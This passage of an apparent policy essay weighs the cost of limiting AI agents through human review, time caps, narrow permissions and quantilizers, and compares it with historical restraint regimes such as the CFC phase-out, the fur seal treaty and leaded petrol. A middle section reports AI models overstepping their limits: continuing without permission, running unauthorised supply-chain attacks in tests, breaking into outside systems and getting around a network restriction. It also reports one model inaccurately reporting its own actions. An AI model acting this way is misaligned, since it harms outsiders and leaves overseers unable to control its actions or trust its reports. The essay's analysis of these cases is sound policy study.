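Even occasional human review can make up most of the cost of a job. The cost formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns a small cost to each decision the agent makes alone and a larger one to each decision it passes to a person. If an agent makes 100 decisions alone at 1 cent each, the job costs $1. If it passes ten of them to a person at $2 each, the job costs $20.90.

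Much of this attention goes to actions nobody objects to. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests, and Anthropic has also reported 97%. If each decision takes ten seconds, users spend between two and six minutes for every action they refuse. That time is worthwhile if the refused action would have deleted a customer database, but not if it was a harmless search.

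Reviewers also judge less well when requests come too often or under time pressure, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. If approval becomes a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration suggests, and the user accepts delays for little protection. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes slipping incorrect requests into the queue to test for this problem.

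It therefore makes sense to review only some actions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model of how many. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, r the cost of one review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors also spread through later actions that nobody reviews, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then

(1 − a)r + ah(1 + βa),

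and the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is a = (r − h)/(2βh), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5 and harm at 30% of the cost of a review, the user should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm exceeds the cost of a review, the user should review everything.

A deployer, however, counts only the harm it bears itself. Suppose β is still 1.5 and an unreviewed action causes expected harm equal to half the cost of a review. A deployer that bears all the harm should review two thirds of the actions. If half the harm falls on other people, the deployer's h drops to a quarter of the review cost, the formula gives a = 1, and the deployer reviews nothing. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a limit can benefit society by more than it costs and still cost the party that has to keep it more than that party gains.

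### Narrow permissions and caps on time

A user loses nothing by choosing an agent with narrow permissions if those permissions cover the task. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, it acknowledged that these might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). An accountant would probably never notice the change, but a security tester might be unable to use the model for part of the job.

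Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often permissions interrupt an agent's work. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access and 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation before acting. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These shares don't measure how long users took to answer or how many tasks they abandoned.

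A cap on running time would hardly affect most current use. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, so a one-hour cap would have cut off even fewer. But the longest turns probably include the most ambitious work, so the share of value lost could be much larger than the share of turns cut off. These turns had also nearly doubled in length in three months, although they became somewhat shorter afterwards.

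Some projects can't fit within a short time cap. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project of about ten weeks in which an agent ran experiments on the design of AI models, with about 90% of the time spent waiting for computers or training models. A one-day cap on each experiment would have made little difference, because a typical experiment took around 2.5 hours, but a one-day cap on the whole project would have ended it almost immediately unless a person kept renewing it. The researcher already spent one to two hours a day on oversight during active phases, so a daily renewal would have added very little work. For long projects, then, how much a user gives up by accepting a time cap depends mostly on how easy the cap is to renew.

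### Stopping at "good enough"

The price of a modest goal can be calculated exactly for a quantilizer, which draws at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution D of actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal reason for its cap on expected harm. No action a can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D:

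Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If we multiply both sides by the harm each action would cause and sum over all actions, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of D, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one action in 10,000 also causes a disaster that loses 1,000 points. The average score of the top fraction q is 100 − 50q, and the expected loss from disasters is at most 0.1/q.

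| Fraction q | Average score before disasters | Highest possible chance of disaster | Highest expected loss | Guaranteed net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 | 74.8 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 94 |
| 0.045 | 97.8 | 1 in 450 | 2.2 | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 10 | 100 | about 0 |

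Narrowing the choice from the top half of actions to the top 10% adds 20 points and raises the cap on expected loss by only 0.8, but narrowing it from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds less than half a point and raises the cap by 90. The guarantee is best when q is about 4.5%. The real expected loss may be far below the cap, because the quantilizer reaches the cap only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top fraction.

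In this example, a user who chooses the 10% quantilizer over an agent that always scores 100 gives up 5 points. The user gives up more when a few actions are far better than the rest, as when a handful of investments earn most of the return. If scores follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the average of the top fraction q is 2/√q. The top 10% then averages 6.3 and the top 1% averages 20, so a user who chooses the 10% quantilizer over the 1% quantilizer gives up more than two thirds of the average score.

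Users also give up more on long tasks. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.5, some sequences of actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. To limit that increase to a factor of ten, the agent would need a q of about 0.89 at each step. With evenly spread scores, it would then average about 55 points a step, barely better than imitation. A designer could instead rank complete plans, but would then need a trusted distribution over them, which is harder to obtain.

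Best-of-N sampling, a common technique in which a model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the best one, comes close to quantilizing. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so N = 10 has the same cap as drawing from the top 10%. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the method probably stays close to the original model unless N grows exponentially. But with N = 10, the user pays for ten answers to get one. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

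Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, hopping and playing pinball. In each, the score the agent received differed from what the designer wanted. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited the difference and did badly on the real goal. The quantilizers beat them in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only in hopping, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. With five training runs per setting, the experiment is too small to support a general estimate.

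Limiting an optimiser can also backfire, because a limit protects the user only if it keeps the optimiser away from the mistakes in its goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an artificial case with five possible outputs and a faulty scoring rule. Unrestricted optimisation first raised the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while an optimiser restricted to a narrow family of policies finished at 0.60. Under a different faulty rule, whose largest error was on a common output, the restricted optimiser exploited that error and its true reward fell to 0.04.

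### Branwen's case for agents and Drexler's for services

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that users will tend to abandon limited systems. He compares agents with "tool AIs", which recommend the best action to a person but never carry it out. His economic argument is that the slowest step in a process limits the speed of the whole process. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The human's contribution may also shrink. In chess games that paired people with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but players later picked among the computers' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

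Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next, so it can learn more with fewer resources. It can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do everything a tool can do and more. He accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow adoption, but expects the pressure to adopt agents to remain.

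A bounded agent acts, so it is not a tool in this sense. It can select its own data and run experiments within a budget, so most of the argument about intelligence doesn't apply to it. The claim that an agent with more options does at least as well as one with fewer assumes that the agent pursues what the user wants. If its goal is faulty, the extra options can make the result worse, as in the five-output example. The argument about the slowest step is harder to answer because it applies to any agent that waits for a person.

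In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead pictures advanced AI systems as providers of services. In a talk of the same name (EA Global, 2018), he describes a service as doing something that somebody wants in bounded time with bounded resources. He adds that research and development is itself a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks, so services could automate the work of improving AI and eventually nearly everything else that people do. According to a summary on the blog Thinking Complete (2019), a combination of bounded services could reach superhuman performance on many tasks. A company looking for a new drug, for example, could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their toxicity and another to plan the trials. It wouldn't need an agent with the open-ended goal of curing a disease.

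Combining services takes work, because somebody has to divide the tasks, pass on the results and notice when the plan should change. This is probably easy for drug development, which has settled stages, and hard for a negotiation that changes by the minute. Drexler also doesn't claim that everyone will be content with services. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. Bounded services may therefore be a good substitute in most work, but a restraint regime still has to deal with users who want something else.

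### How much autonomy people grant

Current use looks more like Drexler's picture, but experienced users are moving in the direction Gwern predicted. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing advance approval with the ability to step in.

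Complex tasks get less supervision, even though mistakes in them may be harder to spot. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications and could not see any human review that customers did later.

It is less clear how much people's involvement improves the work. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions may not have caused the improvement, because the product was also changing and better agents need less help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment in which collaboration with people improved agents' performance, although communication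 problems added steps when the users were simulated. The most common reasons people interrupt Claude Code are to correct it or supply missing technical context, which suggests that the work would still suffer somewhat without them. Human partners also helped chess programs for years before becoming a handicap.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of staying in scope

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its limits. In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", where an AI stops before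 finishing a task. Persistence helps an agent get past obstacles, but it can also lead the agent to exceed its limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off".

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of simulated runs, that model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the models may have behaved differently if they recognised the simulation. Still, these results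 suggest that newer models can be worse at staying within their scope.

Limiting an agent can prevent losses from overstepping, which offsets some of what the user gives up. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum. It also mentions more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images on photo-sharing sites. Much of this damage fell on outsiders. OpenAI had losses too, because it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around a network restriction on 20 September. There seems to be no published estimate of the total losses.

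OpenAI may not have given up much by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later, after resuming training with the models' internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that in OpenAI's own tests the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. Without the same figures for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much capability the company gave up.

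### Would a norm improve bounded agents?

Patents on CFC substitutes more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol, according to Dugoua's more cautious estimate. A binding norm could similarly encourage innovation in bounded agents by guaranteeing them a market, if developers can profit from it. Firms could make agents better at judging when to ask for help, or replace some human approvals with automated checks, as Claude Code's "auto mode" already does. Willison prefers auto mode to constant approval requests, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

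Progress on bounded agents may not close the gap between them and unbounded ones. Research on HFC-134a did not improve CFCs, but research on bounded agents often produces a better model, which a defector can run without the limits. If an agent needs ten hours for a task and a person needs one hour to review the result, the review makes the job 10% longer. If a better model finishes in one hour, the same review doubles the total time, and if it finishes in six minutes, the bounded agent takes eleven times as long as the unbounded one. The gap in speed will therefore probably widen unless reviewing speeds up as much as the work does. The gap in value could still shrink, because more capable agents can also do more damage.

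When users compete, the loss from choosing a bounded agent depends on what their rivals do. Suppose two trading firms pursue the same opportunities, worth 100 a day in total, and the faster firm takes everything. If both wait for human approval, or neither does, each earns 50 a day on average. If only one waits, it earns nothing and the other earns 100. A small delay therefore costs a firm its entire income, whereas switching to a more expensive coolant raised a refrigerator maker's costs by a few per cent. Both trading firms might welcome a norm that bound them equally, since it would spare them the occasional disaster without reducing their earnings, but neither could afford to follow it alone.

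### Scores by type of task

No binding norm exists yet, so these scores apply the test of an affordable substitute to conditions in late 2026.

| Type of task | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks that are easy to check, such as small code changes | Met | Most finish within minutes, and a final check leaves most of the saving intact. Approval of every step is a harder sell. |
| Tasks where a mistake would cost the deployer dearly, such as changes to its own payment system | Met | The expected harm exceeds the cost of a review. |
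| Tasks where a mistake would mostly hurt others | Partly met | The deployer has too little reason to pay for review, unless liability or its reputation supplies one. |
| Long projects, such as scientific research | Partly met | A person can renew a time cap cheaply, but step-by-step approval or quantilizing gives up much of the benefit. |
| Tasks that need wide permissions, such as security testing | Partly met | Some of the work is impossible within the limits. |
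| Contests that reward speed or the single best result, such as fast trading | Not met | A party that keeps its limits alone can lose everything to a rival. |

Overall, this condition is partly met. Contests probably account for a small share of agent use today, since nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering. But contests include finance, cyberattacks and war, where a few defectors could do a great deal of harm.

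## How many producers there were, and what they gained from complying

A substitute spreads faster if the firms selling the old product want their customers to switch, but whether they want this doesn't depend on how many firms there are. A few large companies make most of the cigarettes sold outside China, and for decades they worked together to resist tobacco controls. Millions of motorists, by contrast, keep to the same side of the road because each gains from complying. Having few producers makes coordination easier, but that helps restraint only if the producers prefer restraint to carrying on as before.

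### DuPont's change of sides

By the mid-1970s, DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. CFCs were a bulk commodity, so the largest producer had the lowest costs. They were also expensive to ship relative to their price, which kept production close to the big markets.

The CFC business became less profitable when Americans turned against spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other large companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk even before the federal ban of 1978. Producers had more factories than they needed and couldn't raise their prices, which stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. European producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs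 for sprays, because their governments had rejected a similar ban. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

DuPont had learned that national rules could hurt it while sparing its foreign rivals. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, it had also spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. It then stopped that research, as scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) finds that the industry's research did not resume until 1986, which fits the low patent counts of those years.

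In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and the company expected growth of several per cent a year. In almost every scenario the scientists tested, this growth caused significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at existing levels, and senior managers agreed. DuPont announced its support for international limits that September, after waiting for the main association of CFC producers and users to do so.

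Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont expected a production cap to move customers to substitutes, though an outsider could have seen it as a way to prop up the price of a poor product. Customers would not stay with a chemical whose supply might run out. The substitutes required complicated chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could afford, so DuPont could sell them as specialty chemicals, with smaller volumes and higher margins. But only regulation could create a market for such expensive products.

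DuPont's forecasts show how a market could shrink in volume but bring in more revenue. In 1989 DuPont estimated that HCFCs and HFCs would replace 39% of CFCs by 2000, with recycling and unrelated technologies replacing most of the rest, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). At five to ten times the price of CFCs, that 39% would bring in roughly two to four times the revenue of all the CFCs. By 1993 DuPont had lowered the share to 26%, which would still bring in 1.3 to 2.6 times as much. The new chemicals also cost more to make, so profits would not have risen in proportion.

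DuPont also had little to lose if the plan failed, because CFCs provided only 2% of its revenue in 1987. A company that made only CFCs would have had to consider whether it could survive the change.

In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week or so, DuPont promised to end CFC production entirely. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had made the commercial decision two years earlier. A DuPont vice-president also warned colleagues that if they waited, other producers would announce their withdrawal first, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit.

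### Did industry support the treaty?

Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at EPA, remembers industry opposing the agreement until it was signed. Companies thought they had blocked it and began looking seriously at what they could offer only once it existed, he told Inside Climate News in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

His account can be reconciled with DuPont's 1986 announcement. DuPont had asked for a limit on growth, but the protocol required a 50% cut. The company accepted the cut because it expected stricter domestic rules otherwise, though it still said publicly that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. Its early support helped make an agreement possible, but the agreement went further than any major producer had wanted.

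Inside Climate News also mentions that CFCs had come off patent by the late 1980s, which would have given DuPont another reason to want a new product. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. The basic patents were from around 1930 and had lapsed decades earlier, which supports the officials' account.

The European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty so that it could take their customers. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, provided it left room for some growth. DuPont backed the protocol only after American officials assured it that European firms would gain no advantage. Negotiators limited both production and consumption so that no region would benefit unfairly. But Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks, and the British and French governments continued to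 slow European policy after 1987.

The resistance weakened when Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, changed its position. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its sales, and it was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialty ones. In December 1988 it accepted an eventual phase-out, and the following April it set a deadline of 1995. Greenpeace had been campaigning against the company, but its most visible protest, in which activists climbed cranes at the Frankfurt plant, came after this decision. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early ban. In 1994 Hoechst became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs.

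Falkner attributes the companies' influence to "technological power", the ability to decide which technologies to develop and when to bring them to market. Governments never seriously considered developing the substitutes themselves, so they relied on companies to tell them how quickly a phase-out could happen. DuPont and Atochem, the leading producers of the replacement chemicals called HCFCs, also used this influence to help secure a 1992 rule that allowed some use of HCFCs until 2030.

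However, Falkner doesn't think the companies controlled the outcome. The CFC producers had fought regulation for more than ten years and regarded the treaty as a second-best result. They also couldn't make their customers buy the replacements. European spray makers chose cheaper hydrocarbons. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. They had relied on the solvent CFC-113, which Maxwell and Briscoe call the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. World use of it fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Congress also took some of the expected gains through a tax on CFCs.

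DuPont therefore probably earned less from the change than it had hoped, but that hope influenced its decision in 1986. By 1993 its interests had shifted so far that it planned to stop making CFCs before some of its customers were ready. American car makers warned that 140 million cars still needed CFC coolant, and the government asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

### Keeping production from moving abroad

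A limit on existing producers would have achieved little if new factories had opened in countries outside the treaty. The negotiators tried to prevent this by restricting trade with those countries. Under the original 1987 rules, given in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later to stop importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and refuse new subsidies for such exports. Non-members that could prove they were keeping to the limits were exempt from the import bans.

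Another rule gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join the protocol. The protocol calculates a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so every tonne they sold to a non-member used up part of their own allowance.

The import ban became more powerful as membership grew. Suppose a country earns 100 a year from exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs, and joining the treaty would cost it 40 a year. It stays out if members buy 30% of these exports, because it loses only 30, but joins if they buy 50%, because staying out would then cost it 50. Its own market then closes to the remaining outsiders, which makes joining more attractive for the next country. In Barrett's basic model, an outsider benefits more as cooperation spreads. Under the trade ban it also loses more, and the loss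 can exceed the benefit.

South Korea seems to have joined partly for this reason. Its own production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics industry used CFCs to make goods for export, which were worth $13.5 billion in 1989. The protocol required members to consider banning products made with CFCs, even if the products contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, experts advised against the extra ban because inspectors often couldn't tell whether a manufacturer had used CFCs, and members dropped the idea. The threat may have worked even though members could not have enforced it. The OECD notes that South Korea had other motives too, including access to new technology and a ten-year delay for developing countries.

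China and India were harder to recruit because both could make CFCs and had enormous home markets. If the country in the example earned only 20 a year from its exports, it would stay out even if every other country joined, since joining would still cost 40. DeSombre adds that such producers could have supplied one another and other countries outside the agreement, forming a separate trading bloc. To join, a country in this position needs others to pay part of its costs.

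Members agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund, which richer countries pay into to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The budgets up to 1999 totalled about $1.3 billion, less than American companies had earned from three years of CFC sales before the treaty. Much of the money went back to firms in richer countries, which sold the equipment, chemicals and expertise for the conversions.

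The promise of payment also gave developing countries an incentive to expand first and convert later. They could legally increase their use of CFCs until 1999, and the more they used in the mid-1990s, the higher the level at which the rules would freeze their use. China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's nearly tripled, though economic growth would have raised both anyway. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's executive committee refused to support such projects. It also excluded plants built after August 1995 and required applicants to show that their total use would fall.

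The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving production to escape the treaty, but it could not separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the fund and the other incentives. Companies could also move production to developing countries that had joined the treaty. DeSombre describes companies from richer countries setting up joint ventures there to continue making the old chemicals. The trade ban did not prevent this because both countries were members. The phase-out dates for developing countries limited how long this production could last, although illegal production of CFC-11 continued in China after its deadline.

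### Four governments and the fur seals

Sharing the proceeds of restraint can work in a marine harvest too, if there are few enough parties. Most fur seals in the North Pacific bred on islands belonging to the United States and Russia, and a smaller colony bred on an island that Japan controlled from 1905. On land, hunters could select young males and leave the females to breed. At sea, they shot whatever surfaced, including pregnant females, and lost many of the bodies. Canadian crews hunted at sea because Canada had no breeding islands. An arbitration in 1893 restricted British, Canadian and American hunters around the main American islands, but it did not bind Japan, and Japanese crews came to hunt there.

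In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, agreed to ban commercial hunting of fur seals at sea. The United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins from their islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan promised 10% of its own skins to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, so that both benefited while the herds were recovering.

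The shares made restraint profitable for the countries that gave up hunting at sea. Suppose that Canada could earn 20 a year from hunting at sea, and that the ban allowed the American harvest to recover to 200 a year. Canada's 15% share would then be worth 30, and it would not have to send out any ships. A fifth country could still have sent hunters, but the four governments had closed their markets to skins taken at sea, including London, the centre of the fur seal trade.

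The first full count of the main American herd, in 1912, found about 216,000 seals, and the herd later grew to more than a million. The treaty lasted until 1941, after Japan withdrew, saying the seals were eating too many fish. Few other marine harvests would be as easy to share, because most fish are caught at sea. The seals came ashore on a few islands, whose owners controlled nearly the whole catch and could count the skins.

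### Leaded petrol and its last big producer

The end of leaded petrol shows that having very few producers can also delay restraint. Refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The lead harmed people's brains and hearts. Refiners could avoid it by processing the fuel differently or using other additives, usually for no more than a few US cents a litre. The United States and most of Europe had banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars by 2000. No worldwide treaty covered it, so each country had to decide for itself.

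As countries switched to unleaded petrol, most producers of the additive left the business. Ethyl, the American company that had first sold it, stopped making it in 1994 and bought its supplies from a rival, Octel, which later renamed itself Innospec. By the 2000s Innospec was the only significant producer outside China. It had few competitors in the remaining market, and the additive still provided much of its profit. Innospec lost a customer with each new ban on leaded petrol, whereas a ban on CFCs had given DuPont a market for a more expensive product.

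The company paid bribes to keep its customers. On 18 March 2010 its British subsidiary pleaded guilty at Southwark Crown Court in London to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials between 2002 and 2006. Its American parent pleaded guilty in Washington the same day to offences that included bribing officials in Iraq, partly to ensure that a rival additive failed a field test. The British court fined the subsidiary $12.7 million, and the penalties in both countries totalled about $40 million. A London court sentenced four former executives in 2014.

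Indonesia stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, probably later than it would have without the bribes, although nobody can say how much later. Innospec stopped selling the lead additive for cars in about 2020 but continued to make it for small piston-engined aircraft. Filling stations in Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol for cars, stopped selling it in July 2021.

Nearly all of Innospec's supply came from one plant in north-west England, so the British government could have ended most of the world trade by banning exports. It phased out leaded petrol for British motorists but let the exports continue. Concentrated supply makes a trade easier to stop, but only if the government with authority over the producer is willing to act.

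### Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

Most producers of chemical weapons are states, and very few have held large stocks. Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared stockpiles, which totalled about 72,300 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together 94% of the total. North Korea never joined, and South Korea estimates its stock at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. Adding the higher figure still leaves Russia and the United States with nearly 88% of the total.

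The United States and Russia both had reasons to give up their chemical weapons anyway. Their stocks were ageing and sometimes leaking, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow had already agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. But destroying the stocks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars and took until 2023, and Russia needed foreign money to finish in 2017.

The civilian chemical industry also supported the convention, although in the 1920s American chemical companies had helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war. By the 1990s they earned almost nothing from chemical weapons and had a reputation to protect. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and investigators had traced some ingredients in Iraq's mustard gas to Western suppliers. Companies feared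 that inspectors might expose their trade secrets, but they took part in trial inspections and helped design procedures that limited this risk.

Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't belong to it, much as the Montreal Protocol did with the substances it covered. The main American industry association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it came into force. The industry's support seems to have mattered, although the military and two successive presidents from different parties also backed the treaty.

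The ingredients are much harder to control than the stockpiles because so many companies make or use them. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is a raw material for foam and hard plastics, and chlorine disinfects drinking water. About 5,000 industrial sites around the world are subject to inspection under the convention. Non-state groups can make these weapons too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo produced its own sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Destroying the large stockpiles has removed most of the existing weapons, but states and other groups can still make new ones.

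### Why fishing attracts new producers

The Food and Agriculture Organization counted about 4.9 million fishing vessels in 2022. Most of them fish in the waters of a single country, but thousands fish on the high seas. Sala and colleagues found that 77% of the vessels they tracked there belonged to six fleets, including those of China, Taiwan and Japan. High-seas fishing is therefore more concentrated by country of registration than the number of boats suggests. But an owner whose boat is registered in a country that has accepted a quota can re-register it in one that hasn't.

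Where entry is open, successful restraint also attracts new competitors. Suppose that 50 boats share a stock, and each spends 80 a year and earns 80, so none makes a profit. The owners agree to fish less, the stock recovers, and each boat now earns 120. The profit of 40 attracts other boats until the catch per boat falls and each earns 80 again. The original owners fished less so that the stock could recover, but the newcomers have eliminated their profit. A newcomer needs only a boat to enter such a fishery. When DuPont and its rivals cut CFC production, a newcomer needed expensive technology to sell substitutes, and the treaty closed most export markets to anyone who made CFCs outside it.

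Members of a fishing agreement can try to keep newcomers out, but on the high seas every state has a right to fish, subject to a duty to cooperate in conserving the stock. A state that wants to join usually expects a quota, which comes out of the existing members' shares unless they raise the total catch. The fur seal treaty avoided this problem because the breeding islands already had owners.

Eight Pacific island states control waters that supply about half of the world's skipjack, the main species used in canned tuna. They limit the number of fishing days and sell them to foreign fleets. Their annual income from access fees rose from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million by the end of the decade. These states gain from restraint because few others can offer the same fish and international law lets them exclude boats that haven't paid.

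### Scores for the second condition

The test is whether ten or fewer firms or states control at least nine tenths of supply, and whether they gain from complying.

The score for CFCs is a close decision. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers, but thirteen companies founded the industry's joint programmes for testing substitutes in 1987 and 1988. The result is clearer for governments. In the OECD's figures for 1986, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85% of CFC and halon use among twenty large users, or about 91% with China and Canada. These figures measure use rather than production, but most of the large users also made their own supplies. DuPont expected to gain from complying, while Atochem realised only later that it might.

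| Case | Score | Reason | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Met, narrowly | A few governments could control nearly all of the supply, and the largest company expected to profit from substitutes. Some European producers still resisted. | Production grew in China and India, and the trade ban and the fund helped to bring both into the treaty. |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly met | Two states held most of the stocks and had already decided to destroy most of them, but many others could make new weapons, and some saw no gain in giving them up. | Members have destroyed all the declared stocks, while the ingredients remain widely available. |
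| Fish stocks | Not met | Many fleets shared most stocks, and higher profits attracted more of them. | A few groups of coastal states have closed entry and charge for access. |

The fur seal treaty met the condition in 1911. Leaded petrol met only half of it in the 2000s, because one company controlled most of the supply but stood to lose from every ban.

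## Who makes and runs AI agents, and whether limits pay them

At least four suppliers contribute to each AI agent: a chip maker, a model developer, whoever writes the software through which the model acts, and the deployer. Nobody therefore controls agents the way DuPont controlled how many tonnes of CFCs left its factories. Any of these suppliers could help limit what agents do, but some of the roles have a handful of suppliers and others have millions.

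### From a few chip makers to millions of deployers

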